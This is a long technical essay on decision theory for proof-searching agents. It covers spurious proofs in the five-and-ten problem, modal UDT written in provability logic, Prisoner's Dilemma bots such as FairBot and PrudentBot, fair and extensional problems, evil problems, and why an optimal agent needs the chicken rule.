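Nesov at first hoped that the rule would solve a wider problem. For each action a, S never proves A() ≠ a, so one can add "A() = a" to S without a contradiction and get a consistent theory of what follows from that action. He later found this less interesting than he had expected. One could get something similar by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S can't analyze, but that requires finding every copy of the agent in the environment, which was the original problem. The rule also allows some odd claims about actions the agent rejects,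 even though the theory is consistent.

### Advice for another agent

The post *A different angle on UDT* poses the problem of finding a procedure that takes a description of any environment and any agent in it, and returns the best strategy available to that agent, rather than a procedure for the agent itself to run. Its candidate, GlobalUDT, searches for proofs starting with the best outcome and working down to the worst, as proof-based UDT does. When given its own description as the agent, GlobalUDT becomes proof-based UDT and works, but it can fail badly for other agents.

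Consider an agent that always outputs Low:

```
def A(): return "Low"
def E(): return {"High": 3, "Med": 2, "Low": 1}[A()]
```

The best action available is presumably High. GlobalUDT begins with the outcome 3. PA immediately proves that A() ≠ Med, so it also proves "if A() = Med, then E() = 3". If GlobalUDT tests Med before High, it recommends Med. If it tests High first, it correctly recommends High, but its reasoning is no better, since PA also proves that A() ≠ High.

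The argument that made self-analysis safe doesn't apply here. When the procedure was choosing for itself, a proof of A() ≠ Med could lead it to take Med, which would have made PA's theorem false. Recommending Med to this agent changes nothing, because it will output Low anyway and the theorem will still be true. The chicken rule can't help either, because it works by making the agent do what the theory has ruled out, and an adviser has no control over what this agent does.

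GlobalUDT succeeds with its own description because it can't predict itself. Proving what proof-based UDT will do requires the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove. A stronger adviser can predict the agent, and can give worse advice as a result. Suppose GlobalUDT uses ZFC to advise an agent that uses PA in the five-and-ten problem. ZFC proves that the agent takes the ten, so it proves A() ≠ 5, and from that it proves "if A() = 5, then E() = 10". If the adviser tests five first, it recommends the $5.

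In a parametrised environment, one could answer the question trivially by running E on High, Med and Low and comparing the results. *Embedded Agency* makes a related point about why people find these problems easy from the outside. Anyone who can consider plugging in a different agent has already done "most of the work" by dividing the world into an agent and an environment with a hole for it.

With a constant program, even the meaning of the question may be unclear. *A different angle on UDT* expresses doubt that there is a right answer for the constant agent until someone explains what counts as an agent and how it is embedded in its environment. A commenter gives an example in which the program that always outputs Low appears twice, once as the agent and once as another function. Supposing that the program outputs High could mean changing the agent, the other function or both. Changing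 only the agent gives 3, changing both gives 1, and changing only the other function gives no outcome. The commenter doesn't think any of these is objectively correct.

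## Environments written as formulas of provability logic

The arguments about proof-searching agents use little of the environment's code. They rely on which outcome goes with which action, and on what Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove about the two. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, left out the programs and wrote both the agent and its environment as logical formulas. (Other researchers were already building on the idea in November 2014.)

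Formulas of provability logic contain letters that stand for sentences, connectives such as "and", "not" and "if … then", and the box □ for "PA proves". The symbol ⊤ stands for a trivially true sentence and ⊥ for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. Logicians have studied this kind of logic since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. The standard system is GL, named for Gödel and Löb. *A primer on provability logic* explains that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the letters with sentences of arithmetic. A short calculation in GL can therefore replace a long argument in PA.

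### Translating the programs

In the five-and-ten problem, let a5 and a10 stand for "A() = 5" and "A() = 10", and let o5 and o10 stand for "E() = 5" and "E() = 10". The environment becomes a list with one formula for each outcome:

o5 ↔ a5

o10 ↔ a10

PA proves both lines from the environment's code. Other environments need longer formulas, but in every case GL must be able to prove that exactly one outcome occurs.

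The agent becomes a list of formulas, one for each action. These can contain letters for actions and outcomes, but only inside boxes. A formula is modalised in a letter if every occurrence of that letter is inside a box, and fully modalised if this holds for all its letters. For example, □(a → o) is fully modalised, while "a and □o" is modalised in o but not in a.

The environment's formulas, unlike the agent's, don't have to be modalised. Fallenstein, commenting on Slepnev's post, connects this difference to which program can run the other. An environment can run the agent and use the result, so the action letters may appear anywhere in its formulas. An agent that ran its environment would start a loop, so it has to learn about outcomes through proofs.

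In world2(), the predictor runs agent2(), a hidden copy of the agent, instead of agent(). The translation treats such a copy correctly if PA can prove that it has the same output as the agent. The same letter can then stand for both, because GL allows a sentence to be replaced by a provably equivalent one anywhere, even inside a box. Another commenter, Abram Demski, sees it as a strength of the approach that nobody has to identify the agent within the universe. The agent's reasoning doesn't require this, but whoever writes the environment's formulas still has to find the copy first.

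### How fixed points settle the action and the outcome

The agent's formulas mention the outcomes, and the environment's formulas mention the actions, so the definitions are circular. A circular definition can have no solution, like a ↔ ¬a, or many, like a ↔ a, which every sentence satisfies. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) notes that an earlier approach, in which strategies depend directly on each other's outputs, often has several solutions or none.

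Putting every occurrence of p inside a box removes the problem. A formula φ(p) with this property is called modalised in p, and by the fixed-point theorem of provability logic there is then a formula ψ without p for which GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). Any two solutions are provably equivalent, and a computer can find one from φ. The theorem also covers several formulas that refer to one another. For instance, a ↔ □a has the solution ⊤, and a ↔ ¬□a has the solution ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.

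The theorem can be applied after replacing each outcome letter in the agent's formulas with the environment's formula for that outcome. Every outcome letter was inside a box, so the action letters that replace it are too. The agent's formulas now mention only actions and are fully modalised, so they have a unique solution. Substituting that solution into the environment's formulas gives the outcome.

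Slepnev's smallest example has a single action letter a, a single outcome letter o, and an agent that acts if it can prove that acting leads to o:

a ↔ □(a → o)

| Environment | Solution for a | Does the agent act? | Does o occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o ↔ ⊤ | ⊤ | Yes | Yes |
| o ↔ ⊥ | □⊥ | No | No |
| o ↔ a | ⊤ | Yes | Yes |
| o ↔ ¬a | □⊥ | No | Yes |

Because PA is consistent, the agent doesn't act when the solution is □⊥. It gets o in every case except the one where o is impossible.

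Before the substitution, the environment has a slot for the agent's action, much like a parametrised environment. Afterwards, the action and the outcome are both sentences without propositional letters, like the outputs of constant programs. As cousin_it notes, the outcome then no longer depends explicitly on the action.

### Modal UDT, level by level

Modal UDT is proof-based UDT written in provability logic. As before, it goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o, it checks whether □(a → o) is true for any action a, and it takes the first such action it finds.

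This procedure uses only finitely many tests, so a formula can describe it. Slepnev's version finds all the provable conditionals first and then takes the action with the best outcome. Suppose it can make a true or false and wants o to be true. It chooses a when

□(a → o), or both □(a → ¬o) and ¬□(¬a → o).

The first part covers the case where a provably leads to the good outcome. The second covers the case where a provably leads to the bad outcome and no action provably leads to the good one, so the agent chooses a only because it is first on the list.

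Logicians evaluate such formulas in what they call Kripke frames. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes a frame as a set of possible worlds with a relation that determines which worlds are visible from which. For formulas without letters, a single line of worlds is enough. Call them levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, with all lower levels visible from each level. Three rules connect the levels to PA:

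- □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level.
- PA proves a formula without letters if and only if it is true at every level.
- The formula is actually true if and only if it is true at every level from some point on.

No level is below level 0, so every boxed formula is true there, including □⊥. Level 0 therefore describes a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent.

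Suppose modal UDT faces the five-and-ten problem and tests five before ten. Its first two tests are enough to determine what it does:

| Level | Is □(a5 → o10) true? | Is □(a10 → o10) true? | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | Five | 5 |
| 1 | No | Yes | Ten | 10 |
| 2 and above | No | Yes | Ten | 10 |

Every test succeeds at level 0, so the agent acts on the first one and takes the five. At level 1, the first test fails because the agent took the five at level 0 and got only 5. The second test succeeds at level 1 because the agent never took the ten at a lower level. From level 2 on, the second test succeeds because wherever the agent took the ten at a lower level, it got 10.

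The solution for a10 is ¬□⊥, so PA proves that the agent taking the ten is equivalent to PA being consistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent takes the ten. PA can't prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency.

The same method shows how Benson-Tilsen's agent fails. The agent keeps the first utility it can prove for each action, and it tries 0 first for the ten. At level 0, it proves that the ten leads to 0 and takes the five. At level 1, "the ten leads to 0" is still provable because the agent didn't take the ten at level 0, so it takes the five again. The same happens at every later level, so PA proves that the agent takes the five.

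If modal UDT tests the ten first, it takes the ten at every level. PA then proves that it doesn't take the five, and also proves the spurious conditional a5 → o10. As before, this does no harm because the agent gets the best outcome anyway. (Slepnev had originally written that his design made such conditionals unprovable, and Fallenstein corrected him.)

This procedure has no separate chicken rule, because the search from best to worst already has the same effect. Demski thinks an explicit rule may still be useful for an evidential agent that uses probabilities, because such an agent can't condition on an action of probability zero.

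#### Computing the action without an oracle

The level method replaces proof-based UDT's halting oracle with a finite calculation. A box is true at a level only if its contents are true at every lower level, so once it is false, it stays false at all higher levels. Each test can therefore change only once, from true to false. If two consecutive levels agree on every test, all later levels agree with them.

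With m actions and n outcomes, modal UDT has at most mn tests. If the environment's own formulas contain no boxes, nothing in the calculation can change after mn + 1 levels.

Barasz and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that calculates how agents of this kind behave towards each other. Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a very long time. *A primer on provability logic* suggests that this may not matter for short formulas, and the program was fast enough to check their paper's examples. When the program was later extended to modal UDT, its output contradicted a proof worked out on a whiteboard, and the mistake turned out to be in the proof.

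A program that calculates what an agent does can differ from the agent in what PA can prove about it. Suppose an ordinary program works through the levels, finds that modal UDT takes the ten, and outputs "ten". PA can prove that this program outputs "ten" by writing out its run, although it can't prove that modal UDT takes the ten. Most environments won't treat the program and the agent differently, but an environment that checks what PA can prove about the agent might.

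#### What the formulas cannot express

Arbital's *Modal combat* notes that provability logic trades expressive power for decidability, since it has no quantifiers. A formula can't express "for every opponent" or "for some number", and it needs a separate letter for each outcome, so the list of outcomes must be finite.

The formulas also have no probabilities. One workaround is to use expected values as outcomes. In counterfactual mugging, paying would lead to the outcome "expected value 4,950" and refusing to "expected value 0". Demski thinks this works when the exact probabilities are known, but is unrealistic in complicated problems where the expected values are too hard to calculate. He suggests looking for proofs that an action yields at least a certain expected value. If an agent were uncertain which of all possible programs is its universe, it would have infinitely many outcomes, so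 the level method wouldn't apply and the agent would have to limit its search time instead.

The box also doesn't record the length of a proof, so a ten-line proof counts the same as one too long for any computer to store. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources for writing and checking proofs. Some results about cooperation therefore don't depend on unlimited proof searches, but the simple calculation by levels no longer works in the bounded setting.

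### An opponent as an environment

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the environment is mostly the other player. Let c mean that the agent cooperates and q that its opponent cooperates. With the same payoffs as before, the outcomes are:

- 3 if the opponent cooperates and the agent defects (q ∧ ¬c)
- 2 if both cooperate (q ∧ c)
- 1 if both defect (¬q ∧ ¬c)
- 0 if the agent cooperates and the opponent defects (¬q ∧ c)

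Replacing q with a formula for what an opponent does turns that opponent into an environment. An exact copy of the agent has the formula c. Barasz and colleagues study several other opponents. CooperateBot always cooperates, so its formula is ⊤, and DefectBot always defects, so its formula is ⊥. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the agent cooperates with it, so its formula is □c.

Modal UDT does well against the first three. Suppose it tests cooperation before defection. Against its copy, it cooperates at level 0, defects at level 1, and cooperates at every level from 2 on. It defects at level 1 because it has not defected at a lower level, so "defecting leads to 3" is vacuously true there. At level 2, that conditional fails, and the agent goes on to prove that cooperating leads to 2. Against either constant opponent, the agent defects from level 1 on, scoring 3 against CooperateBot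 and 1 against DefectBot. FairBot is a harder environment because its formula puts the agent's action inside a box.

#### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues give both players formulas of this kind. They define a modal agent as one that decides whether to cooperate according to a fully modalised formula about what its opponent does against it and against certain simpler modal agents. The fixed-point theorem determines what any two modal agents do against each other.

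When FairBot meets another FairBot, the equations are c ↔ □q and q ↔ □c. Both boxes are true at level 0, so both players cooperate there. The same then holds at level 1 and every later level, so PA proves that they cooperate. Slepnev first proved this, using Löb's theorem. The two FairBots don't need identical source code. They can be written in different programming languages and can even use different formal theories, if the theories share enough of the relevant reasoning.

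FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would bring a higher payoff at no risk. Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing this as decent behaviour towards a trusting opponent, because almost anything can count as a CooperateBot. They give the example of a cold virus that could mutate and make its host much sicker but almost certainly won't, and nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

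An alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and a stronger theory proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The stronger theory is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The axiom is needed because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA is consistent, so PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

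Written as an environment, PrudentBot needs two letters for the agent, c for cooperating with PrudentBot and d for cooperating with DefectBot:

q ↔ □c ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬d)

The outcome depends on what the agent would do in a game it isn't playing, as in counterfactual mugging. The two letters work like a strategy that gives one action for each of two observations. The extra letter is unavoidable. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent whose formula mentions only the opponent's action towards itself can't provably cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Once PA has proved that FairBot cooperates, such an agent can't distinguish the two.

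Modal agents also can't respond to details of source code. If PA proves that two opponents behave alike against everyone, a modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot, an older design that cooperates only with exact copies of its own source code, is therefore not a modal agent. For the same reason, a modal environment can't pay a dollar to agents whose source code is a prime number. But it can pay agents according to what PA proves about their actions, which a parametrised environment can't do just by calling a strategy.

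### Odd conclusions about the action not taken

Modal UDT can choose badly even when it proves exactly one outcome for each action. Consider an environment with two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst:

best ↔ a1 ∧ ¬□¬a1

middle ↔ a2

worst ↔ a1 ∧ □¬a1

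The exception looks irrelevant. If PA proves only truths, it never proves that an agent avoids an action which that agent takes. Any agent that takes action 1 therefore gets the best outcome, including one that does so without thinking. Modal UDT nevertheless takes action 2:

| Level | Action | Is □¬a1 true? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Worst |
| 1 | 2 | No | Middle |
| 2 and above | 2 | No | Middle |

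The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where every boxed formula is true, including □(the agent doesn't take action 1). The outcome there is the worst one, so the conditional "if the agent takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome" is true at every level, and PA proves it. At level 2, the agent finds no proof that either action leads to the best outcome. It then finds a proof that action 2 leads to the middle outcome.

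The trouble arises because the chicken rule guarantees only that the agent takes each alternative action in some model of PA. A model of PA is any structure that satisfies PA's axioms. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, but others contain extra elements, and an extra element can count as the code of a proof that doesn't exist. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of PA. So if PA proves that action a leads to outcome o, then o occurs in every model in which the agent takes a.

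If the agent doesn't actually take a, the ordinary numbers are not among the models in which it does. The chicken rule guarantees that there are other such models, but in them the agent takes a because the sentence "PA proves that the agent does not take a" is true there. The agent therefore judges an action it doesn't take only by models in which that sentence is true. This usually doesn't change the outcome, but in this environment the payoff depends on whether the sentence is true.

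The example doesn't unfairly penalize modal UDT. Although the environment depends on what PA proves about the agent, every agent that actually takes action 1 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT fails because PA can't prove that the exception never applies.

The failure is also hard to detect from the agent's proofs. When a payoff depends directly on whether PA is consistent, the agent may find no proof of what an action leads to, and the missing proof is a warning. Here, for each action, the agent proves one outcome and cannot prove that it won't take that action, and its choice is correct by the standard of provable conditionals.

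Giving the agent a stronger theory helps only in some cases. Suppose modal UDT searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, while the environment still checks proofs in PA. If the agent tests action 1 first, it takes action 1 at every level and ends up with the best outcome. If it tests action 2 first, it takes action 1 only at level 2, where the outcome is again the worst, and it ends up with the middle outcome as before. If the environment also checks proofs in the stronger theory, the agent fails whichever action it tests first.

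## Which environments judge an agent only by its outputs

An environment can respond to facts about an agent's code that are unrelated to how the agent chooses, as in the earlier example that pays a dollar if the code is a prime number. In 2011, commenters on one of Slepnev's posts disagreed about whether this is a decision problem.

A defender of parametrised environments argued that an environment that grades an agent on whether its code is prime is not a decision problem, because it grades the method for finding an answer and ignores the answer. The reply was that it is a decision problem in which the agent's choice happens not to matter. The one odd exception would be a case where jumping on the right foot makes it slightly more likely that whoever wrote the agent's code made it prime. Another participant granted that no agent can control every such environment, and suggested defining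 a class of "fair" environments and trying to solve only those.

A fair class, whose environments judge an agent only by its outputs, matters most for comparing decision theories. Adding a blank line to a program can change whether its source code, read as a number, is prime without changing what the program does. An environment that rewards prime source code could therefore score two agents differently even though they behave identically.

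### Outcomes fixed by the action, the strategy or the code

Let E[A] be the outcome when the code of agent A fills the agent's place in environment E. The environment is extensional if E[A] = E[B] whenever A and B give the same action for every possible observation. A and B may be written in different programming languages and compute their actions in completely different ways.

| What fixes the outcome | Example | Extensional? |
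|---|---|---|
| The action the agent takes | Taking $5 or $10 | Yes |
| The whole strategy, including actions for observations the agent never makes | Counterfactual mugging | Yes |
| The agent's code | A dollar for a prime number | No |

Counterfactual mugging shows why the second row is separate from the first. If the coin lands tails, the agent takes no action, but its payoff still depends on whether it would have paid on heads.

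Every parametrised environment is extensional, because it can only call the strategy and use the answers.

A condition on an agent's outputs also requires a way to interpret them. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one doesn't. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means in that country, and the paper argues that no fact beyond such interpretation determines which algorithm a physical process runs. In a formal environment, the programming language fixes the interpretation, but for a physical agent someone has to supply one before the condition can be applied.

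### Decision-determined problems

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) defines a similar class, decision-determined problems, in which the payoffs depend on what the agent decides and on nothing else about the agent.

A record of past results can't establish that an environment judges an agent only by its outputs. In Yudkowsky's example, everyone who chose vaccine A was sick for a week and everyone who chose vaccine B was sick for a month, so the choice seems to determine the outcome. But people with a certain genotype would be sick for only a day after vaccine B, and by coincidence none of them ever tried it. Yudkowsky therefore applies the condition to the computation that produces the outcome. No step of that computation may refer to any property of the agent except what it chooses in decisions it faces at some point in the problem.

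Newcomb's problem passes this test. The mechanism refers to the agent's choice twice, when the predictor fills the box and when the agent chooses. The predictor may also act randomly, for example by filling the box with probability 90% for an agent that takes one box. Nozick's original version fails because a footnote specifies that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin. Two agents that both take one box can then get different amounts because of how they decided.

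On a strict reading, Yudkowsky's condition that a problem be decision-determined is narrower than extensionality. In counterfactual mugging, the payment on tails depends on how the agent would answer a request that it receives only on heads, so the problem is extensional but not decision-determined.

Yudkowsky also defines action-determined problems, in which the mechanism refers only to actions the agent has already taken. Newcomb's problem is not one of these, because the predictor moves first. Yudkowsky notes that every decision theorist would take one box if the predictor instead filled the opaque box after watching the agent choose. The payoffs would still be 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, so the map from actions to outcomes doesn't capture the difference that matters to a causal theorist.

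### Whether fairness favours one theory

Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria, who knows the true map from decisions to outcomes in any decision-determined problem and picks the decision with the highest expected utility. No other agent can systematically beat her on these problems. He says causal agents are equally hard to beat on action-determined problems.

Defenders of functional decision theory claim that it does best on fair problems, where payoffs depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on its algorithm. The obvious objection is that this definition favors the theory from the start. If fair problems had to be action-determined, with payoffs depending only on what the agent does, Newcomb's problem would not count as fair, and causal agents' lower payoffs on it would not count against them.

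*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) objects to a causal argument on much the same grounds. Causal theorists hold that taking both boxes dominates taking one because it pays 1,000 more whatever the forecast. The paper argues that each way of imagining alternative actions has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral test. It favors comparing how much utility each theory achieves in practice, but that comparison needs a set of problems, and the choice of set can also be challenged as not neutral.

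Yudkowsky has a good answer to part of this. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, and Gloria makes the same choices there as a causal agent, so she loses nothing by handling the wider class. He also argues that the wider class matters in real life, using Derek Parfit's story of a traveller stranded in the desert. Rescuing him would cost a selfish driver $20 in food and gas, and she will do it only if she expects him to pay her $100 afterwards. If his face shows that he won't pay, she leaves him there. She isn't trying to reward irrationality, and if she can read his intentions even a tiny bit, the causal calculation is slightly wrong.

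However, the same story weakens the case for excluding environments that respond to more than an agent's decisions. Yudkowsky concedes that people who reason in different ways may blush more or less readily, so a real driver responds to more than the traveller's decision. Gloria's method doesn't apply to that problem.

Opponents that reason about each other raise a similar difficulty. In an ultimatum game, one player demands a share of some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Critics consider an opponent that accepts a rock's demand for $9 but refuses the same demand from a reasoning player. Defenders call this game unfair because the payoff depends on the player's algorithm. One critic replied that an agent shouldn't count as fair if its participation makes games unfair.

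*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses a symmetry argument to defend the restriction to fair problems. For any theory, one can invent a world that punishes its followers, so such a world can't count against one theory in particular. This is a sound reason to exclude the prime-number environment and others like it. It doesn't help us choose between action-determined and decision-determined problems, because both definitions already exclude those worlds.

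Two people can also agree that a problem is extensional and disagree about how to score it. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent choosing between two open boxes. Taking the left one sets off a bomb that burns the agent to death, and taking the right one, which is empty, costs $100. A predictor who errs once in 10²⁴ cases put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box, and she left a note saying so. If she had predicted left, there would be no bomb.

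The strategy of taking the left box loses nothing unless the predictor errs, so it does better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* calls the recommendation to take the left box absurd, because the agent can see the bomb and knows exactly what each box will do to it. It also objects that the theory's defenders don't make clear whether they are evaluating acts, agents or decision procedures. Extensionality doesn't settle this, because it specifies only what the outcome may depend on, not what a decision theory should be judged by.

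### Evil problems

Some extensional environments defeat a particular decision theory without checking which agent is playing. A LessWrong contributor built several to defeat Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT).

In one such problem, the environment simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The real agent then chooses between taking only the opaque box and taking both boxes, as in Newcomb's problem. An agent running TDT reasons that its choice will match the simulation's, so it takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the opaque box is full, take both and get $1,001,000.

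Every agent receives 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,001,000 for taking both, so the environment is extensional. TDT takes one box, which is the worse choice. The program world2() has the same structure, with agent2() as the simulated agent.

An evil problem has a fixed target, and other agents can profit from knowing what the target does. If the environment instead simulates whoever is actually playing and puts $100 in the box that the simulation did not choose, no deterministic agent can win, so losing isn't evidence against any theory.

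An agent that the environment targets gains little by choosing at random. In a second problem, there are ten boxes, and the environment puts $1,000,000 in the one that a TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number in a tie. A TDT agent does best by taking each box with probability 1/10. The money is then in box 1, and an agent that isn't running TDT can take it.

#### The version in provability logic

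It may seem unclear whether such a problem is well defined, since the target has to reason about an environment that depends on what the target does. The fixed-point theorem answers this for theories written as modal formulas. Let a1 and a2 be the player's actions, and let b1 and b2 be the sentences that the target theory takes action 1 or action 2 in this environment. The environment is:

best ↔ (a1 ∧ b2) ∨ (a2 ∧ b1)

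second-best ↔ (a1 ∧ b1) ∨ (a2 ∧ b2)

The player gets the best outcome by acting differently from the target theory. The theorem supplies b1 and b2 as formulas with no sentence letters, so they stay the same whichever agent is playing. When the target theory itself plays, its action matches the target's, so it gets the second-best outcome.

Suppose the target is modal UDT, the version of proof-based UDT written in provability logic, and it tests action 1 first:

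| Level | Is □(a1 → best) true? | Is □(a2 → best) true? | Target's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | No | Yes | 2 |
| 2 and above | No | No | 1 |

From level 2 on, the target finds no proof that either action leads to the best outcome, so it takes action 1, which it proves leads to the second-best. An agent that always takes action 2, without any reasoning, gets the best outcome.

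One can build an environment like this for any modal decision theory with at least two actions and two outcomes, so no single modal theory can get the best available outcome in every extensional environment. Gloria avoids this limit because Yudkowsky gives her the true map from decisions to outcomes, whereas an actual theory has to derive that map from a description of the environment.

One reader objected that these problems rely on a computational trick. The winner has to work out what the target does, so it thinks longer than the target or knows something the target doesn't. The target might do equally well if it knew the winner's answer. This objection to the conclusion that every theory is flawed is reasonable, and it suggests asking whether an agent that follows a given theory does well once it has enough information.

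### Adding axioms to modal UDT

For modal UDT, extra axioms can supply the missing information, provided that GL, the standard system of provability logic, can prove that the environment is extensional. Let P(a) be the environment's list of outcome formulas when the agent's actions are the list a. The environment is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where ↔ between two lists means that every formula in one is equivalent to its counterpart in the other.

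An environment judges an agent only by its outputs if the action letters appear only outside boxes, as they do in the evil problems. This can fail when they appear inside, as in FairBot's formula □c. One agent may cooperate according to the formula ⊤ and another according to ¬□⊥. Both cooperate, since PA is consistent, but PA can prove this only about the first. FairBot therefore cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

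An environment can also be extensional without being provably so. In the earlier example where action 1 leads to the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent avoids it, every agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. GL can't prove this because it can't prove that PA is sound, so the following theorems don't cover this case.

#### Optimality with the right axiom

For every provably extensional environment, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any modal agent if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom. PA with the axiom φ proves a sentence ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so a test for ψ in the stronger theory can be written as □(φ → ψ), without new logical machinery.

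To find φ, run the environment on an agent that always takes action 1, then on one that always takes action 2, and so on. Let φ be the statement of all the results. The proof then has three steps:

1. Let j be the best outcome that any action leads to, and let i be the first action on the list that leads to it. If modal UDT takes i, then by extensionality it gets what an agent that always takes i would get. PA with φ therefore proves "if I take i, I get j".
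2. The search reaches this proof unless it stops sooner. It could stop sooner only by finding a proof that some action leads to a better outcome, or that an earlier action on the list leads to j.
3. If it did stop sooner, it would take that action. Everything PA proves from a true axiom is true, so the action really would lead to the outcome in the proof. That contradicts the choice of j or i.

φ can fairly be called an answer key, and the theorem turns modal UDT into Gloria by giving it the map. But some proof-searching agents fail even with the answer key. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves the correct payoff for both bills, yet Benson-Tilsen's agent takes the five because it finds a spurious proof first.

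#### Doing as well as a known rival

The strengthened theorem in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* applies to any rival modal theory and any provably extensional environment. It requires only that PA with a true axiom φ prove which action the rival takes there and which outcome it gets. Modal UDT, searching for proofs with φ, then gets an outcome at least as good.

The proof is similar. If the rival takes action i and gets outcome j, extensionality lets modal UDT prove that it would also get j by taking i. Modal UDT either stops at that proof or has already stopped at a proof for an outcome at least as good.

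The theorem requires a proof of the rival's outcome because a proof of its action alone isn't enough. Suppose an environment fills the opaque box if a simulated UDT agent takes one box after being told that a causal agent takes both. The real UDT agent has the same information and expects its choice to match the simulation's, so it takes one box while the causal agent gets 1,001,000. To prove the causal agent's payoff, the UDT agent would have to prove that the simulated agent takes one box. The real agent would then have a proof that it doesn't take both, so it could prove that taking both leads to 1,001,000. It would therefore take both, and what it had proved about the simulation would be false.

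#### One family of axioms for every problem

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* includes a simplification by Fallenstein and Herreshoff that uses only consistency axioms, so the axiom φ doesn't have to be tailored to the environment. The sentence □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, is true at levels below n and false from level n on. A modal formula without letters stops changing its truth value at some level, so once n is large enough, PA with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ proves the formula if it is true and refutes it if it is false. This covers every fact in the answer key.

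In the evil problem above, the target's action stops changing at level 2. The axiom ¬□□⊥, which means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, is therefore enough to prove that the target takes action 1. Modal UDT with this axiom takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. But this version has its own evil problem, where it would need a larger n to get the best outcome. For each provably extensional environment, every large enough n works, but no single n works for all of them.

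*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* adds that the result should also hold for a version of modal UDT that uses the chicken rule instead of searching from the best outcome down.

### Why an optimal proof-searching agent needs the chicken rule

The chicken rule makes an agent take any action that it provably won't take. Benson-Tilsen proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that always chooses well has to follow this rule, which can otherwise look like an arbitrary patch.

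In his setting, the agent has finitely many actions, and the environment returns a natural number as the utility. The agent learns about the environment only by asking an oracle whether PA proves sentences of the form "if the agent takes a, the utility is u". He makes two assumptions:

- The environment is transparent, meaning that for each action, PA proves at least one such sentence.
- The agent halts with an action for every pattern of answers that is compatible with the environment's payoffs, including patterns that never occur.

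If such an agent gets the highest available utility in every simple environment (one that just looks up the agent's action in a table of utilities), it must use the chicken rule against each action in turn and then take the action with the highest provable utility. The order in which it checks the actions may depend on the utilities it has already found.

Consider a table in which action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10. For each action, either PA proves only the correct utility, or it proves that the agent doesn't take the action and so proves every utility. Compare two agents:

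| Provable utilities for action 1 | Provable utilities for action 2 | Agent without the rule | Agent with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | Takes 1 | Takes 1 |
| Only 5 | All | Takes 1 | Takes 2 |
| Only 5 | Only 10 | Takes 2 | Takes 2 |

The remaining combination, in which PA proves all utilities for action 1 and only 10 for action 2, can't occur for either agent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and both agents would take action 1. A proof that the agent avoids action 1 would therefore let PA prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA would then be inconsistent, and it would prove all utilities for action 2 as well.

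The agent without the rule looks sensible, because it takes the 10 when it sees both correct payoffs. But it never sees them:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 2. Then PA proves all utilities for action 2, so the agent is in one of the first two rows and takes action 1.
2. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 2, then the agent doesn't take action 2".
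3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 2. The agent is in the second row and gets 5.

This argument doesn't depend on the payoff of 10, so the agent would still take action 1 if the payoff of action 2 were a million. To avoid this, an agent has to take action 2 in the second row, as the chicken rule requires. PA then can't prove that the agent avoids action 2, because the agent would respond to such a proof by taking action 2, which would make the conclusion false. The agent is therefore in the third row and gets 10.

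With more actions, the general proof repeats this step. One starts with the action the agent takes when PA proves everything, reveals that action's true utility, and checks what the agent does next. If the agent repeats an action before all the utilities have been revealed, it really takes that action, whatever the remaining utilities are. One can then raise one of those utilities to make the agent's choice a bad one.

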